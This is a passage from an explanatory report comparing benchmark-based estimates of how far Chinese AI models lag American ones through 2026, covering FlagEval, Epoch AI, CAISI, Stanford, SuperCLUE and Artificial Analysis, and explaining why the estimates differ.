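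The choice of models can explain much of the gap. All three Chinese models came from Alibaba, which had released them in December 2024 and January 2025, at least half a year before GPT-5. Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested newer Chinese models on other questions in *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, where ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 85 per cent, six points behind GPT-5. ROME shows that Alibaba's open-weight vision models of early 2025 were far below the leading American models of that summer, but it is little evidence of how the best Chinese models available by then compared.

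### Gemini 3 Pro and the end of the text tests

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the team ran it once through most of the text questions. It answered all 41 college questions correctly, solved 30 of the 31 Connections puzzles, and got 17 out of 19 on both the ciphers and the radio-style puzzles. On the college questions, the gap with the Chinese models tested in September grew from 14 points to 38. The team added no new Chinese models, so the 38-point gap is between a model from November and one from May.

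Qin and colleagues concluded that their text questions had reached saturation, meaning the best models now score too high for the questions to separate them. Gemini 3 Pro solved 17 of the 19 ciphers, so a new Chinese model that did the same would look equal to it, even if it were much weaker on harder ciphers.

Contamination may have helped, since some of the questions had been online for months by then. The perfect college score is also a little suspicious because the team had kept a few questions whose official answers depend on assumptions made in the course, and a model that had never seen those answers might be expected to miss at least one. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the risk but say that Gemini 3 Pro did just as well on a new set of prompts.

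Not every text task was saturated. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.7 on instruction following, well below GPT-5. It scored 87.3 on multi-turn instructions and 82.5 on long-context queries, below the best Chinese models on both. The team published no LeetCode score for it.

The team nevertheless decided to stop updating the text part because writing questions hard enough for the newest models had become too expensive. It said it was "very pessimistic about the remaining value of problem-based evaluation" at a reasonable cost. The team gave Gemini 3 Pro the full four runs only on ROME, where there was still room to improve. The model got less than half of the spatial questions and visual puzzles right.

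In March 2026 the project site listed no later study, and FlagEval does not seem to have repeated the comparison. Its research therefore includes no scores for the Chinese reasoning models that followed DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next.

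## How the results compare with other estimates of the gap

FlagEval's voters rated the best Chinese and foreign text models almost level in early 2025, but OpenAI was far ahead on its hard problems later that year. Other evaluators' estimates differ just as widely. DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the company's own results suggested that the model was about two months behind the best American ones. A US government agency put the lag at eight months. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests contain, and less of it from the testers' nationality.

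### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, an American research institute, merges the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average would mislead, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, Epoch borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model gets one ability number, *a*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *d*, which is the ability needed to score 50 per cent, and a slope, *s*, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Then:

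predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*a* − *d*)))

A program looks for the numbers that best predict all the known scores at once. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the top of the index over that period was American.

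Epoch's scores agree well with FlagEval's tests of reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 146.8 points. Three strong Chinese models released between September and December 2025 (Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2) score between 144 and 146. The margins of error overlap, so these models may have equalled o3, but none had clearly passed it after more than seven months. FlagEval's team, using its own questions, also found o3 ahead of every Chinese model on six tasks.

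The seven-month average covers models up to about December 2025. A newer estimate from Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same comparison, because the best open-weight models by then were Chinese. From January to May 2026, the open-weight models were on average four months, or eight index points, behind the closed ones.

Those two numbers are consistent if American models improved unusually fast in early 2026, because each month of lag then corresponded to more points. Epoch AI also finds that the best models have gained an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that slower pace eight points would take seven months.

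### The US government's evaluations

The May 2026 estimate of eight months comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's earlier models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking were behind the leading American models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a simpler version of Epoch's method that gives each question a difficulty but no slope. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

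On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The gap varied enormously between tests:

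| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

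DeepSeek's two-month figure is based on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose. CAISI added tests missing from DeepSeek's report, including PortBench and a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, neither of which is public. Contamination or tuning the model to well-known public tests could have inflated DeepSeek's results.

CAISI has an interest too, since it is part of the Department of Commerce, which put BAAI on the Entity List. It chose its tests before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard against picking ones that embarrass a Chinese company. But it still had to choose how to weight them, and cybersecurity, where DeepSeek did worst, makes up a fifth of the total.

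Some accounts of the May estimate, such as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, present CAISI's evaluation as evidence that the gap was widening. CAISI's written findings include the eight-month lag but no claim that it had grown.

CAISI's next full evaluation suggested the opposite. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June by Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. In cybersecurity, it matched a model that was only four months old.

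Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it together, but only on cybersecurity. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The best American models completed 28.5.

### Stanford's percentages and the Chinese-language tests

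Stanford University's annual AI Index gives the smallest gaps. In its 2025 edition, which uses scores from the American site LM Arena, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.26 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.70 per cent in February 2025. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), the 2026 edition describes the gap as "effectively closed".

A percentage gap between arena scores has little meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage a lot without changing any prediction about votes. The difference in points is more useful. With leading scores around 1,400, a gap of 1.70 per cent is about 24 points, which means users prefer the American model about 53 per cent of the time. FlagEval-Arena's ranking of March 2025 was similarly close, so Chinese voters can't be the only reason for its near-tie.

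The gap shrank even more sharply on SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking that tests models in Chinese. The difference between the best foreign and Chinese models fell from 30.12 per cent in May 2023 to 1.29 per cent in August 2024, then rose to about 8 per cent after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

In HKU Business School's 2025 tests, which were also in Chinese, whether a Chinese model led depended on the difficulty of the problems. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, in its thinking mode, came first in general reasoning. On harder problems from olympiads, which are competitions for the strongest students, GPT-5 scored 48 and the best Chinese model scored 28.

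The Chinese and American evaluators both report small gaps on ordinary requests and large gaps on hard problems, so nationality does not appear to drive their estimates.

### Why the estimates differ

A tiny gap in points can correspond to a long lag. Suppose an American company releases three models in a year, and each is scored on an easy test and a hard one.

| American model released in | Easy test | Hard test |
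|---|---|---|
| January | 94% | 20% |
| May | 95% | 35% |
| September | 96% | 50% |

In September a Chinese company releases a model that scores 94 per cent on the easy test, two points behind, and 20 per cent on the hard one, 30 points behind. It has only now matched the January model on both tests, so it is eight months behind. Eight months of progress adds only two points on the easy test because scores there are already close to 100 per cent.

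The easy test also measures the lag poorly. If it has 50 questions, each is worth two points, so one lucky guess would make the Chinese model look eight months more advanced. CAISI's competition mathematics test has 55 questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on it.

A change to the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, shows how much the difficulty of the tests matters. In October 2026 the company replaced several of the tests with harder ones and moved most of the index to private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The best American model's lead over Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top Chinese model, grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* had listed the model fourth on the old version, with 55 points.

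Kimi K3.1 Pro fell behind on only some of the new tests. It scored 67 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and beat every American model. On a similar test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63. A company that wants help with routine programming would therefore see quite a different gap from a laboratory that wants help with research.

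Two indexes can give different lags for the same model even when the tests don't change. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's older index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. The older index gave more than half its weight to agents and short programming tasks, which Chinese developers had focused on. The Epoch figure is preliminary because it uses only the first few benchmark results for Kimi K3.

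Saturation can also make a gap appear to close over the years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore warn, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks. Saturation may partly explain SuperCLUE's figure of 1.29 per cent, though the benchmark's questions could still reveal a better model when o1 arrived.

Language probably affects the results too, as it did in FlagEval's tests, but nobody can measure its effect from these estimates because the Chinese and English tests use different questions. Still, GPT-5's 20-point lead on olympiad problems in Chinese is too large to attribute to English.

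The choice of models can shift an estimate by months. CAISI's eight-month figure depends on DeepSeek V4 Pro being the best Chinese model of the time, but in April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 52 points, compared with 54 for the best open-weight models and 60 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos Preview that month, but gave access only to selected organisations. Counting it doesn't change how long ago American models were at the Chinese level, but it raises the level that Chinese models have to reach.

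scaling01 calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind looking backward on Epoch's index. Looking forward, scaling01's central estimates are that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview nine to eleven months after its release. The forward figure is a forecast and much less certain, but it is closer to what people mean when they ask how long China needs to catch up.

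Finally, estimates of the gap depend on when they are made. The lag is lowest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. GLM-5.2 was six months behind in June 2026. If no better Chinese model had followed, the lag would have been nine months by September without any change in either country's pace. American releases immediately widen the gap in points, as o1 did on SuperCLUE, but don't change the backward-looking lag that day.

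### Objections to the Western and Chinese tests

Critics of the Western indexes can fairly say that ranking the most capable models ignores what most customers buy. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of an average task in its index at $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A business processing a million routine documents might accept a slightly weaker model at a twenty-sixth of the price. Cloutier and colleagues consider Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 good enough for many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that China has dozens of strong developers, which a comparison of only the best models also misses.

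All of this is relevant to who will win customers, but it doesn't make the best Chinese models more capable. The savings are also smaller in a fairer comparison. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both could solve. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. The strongest Chinese models are no longer especially cheap either. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

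Critics say Chinese tests contain too few hard tasks and suit domestic models, and some evidence supports this. SuperCLUE showed Chinese and foreign models nearly tied in August 2024, although Epoch has never measured a lag of less than four months. FlagEval's early leaderboards used Chinese examination questions, and its arena included mostly Chinese models.

But SuperCLUE and FlagEval have also published results that put China well behind, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely. SuperCLUE reported that the gap widened after o1, and FlagEval reported a large lead for OpenAI in 2025. A Chinese-language test is also the right one for people who will use a model in Chinese. The criticism that the questions are too easy is stronger, and it applies equally to LM Arena.

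### The gap in late 2026

The gap seemed to be closing in the summer and early autumn of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 per cent.

The Artificial Analysis redesign came less than three weeks later, and new American models soon widened the gap further. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that by early December Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 12th with 47. The lead had grown from 3 points to 18. The redesign's harder tests account for nine of those 15 extra points. The other six came afterwards, as the leading score rose by seven points and Kimi's by one.

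祁 thinks the wider gap may last. American companies are trying harder to stop competitors from training models on the output of Claude and GPT, a shortcut known as distillation, and they increasingly use their own best models to develop the next ones. But 祁 accepts that there is not yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in the speed of progress.

The gap looks smaller when measured in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models as of 3 December. This estimate is compatible with an 18-point deficit if American models have improved very quickly since the end of the summer. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a longer lag of up to nine months.

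Three months is probably too low as an overall figure, because GLM-5.2 was six months behind on CAISI's broader set of tests in June and Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index in July. A lag of roughly three to six months fits the newest measurements best, though it could be nine months on the hardest work. This estimate covers only publicly available models. The true gap is larger if American companies are still holding back their most capable models, as scaling01 argues they were in mid-2026.
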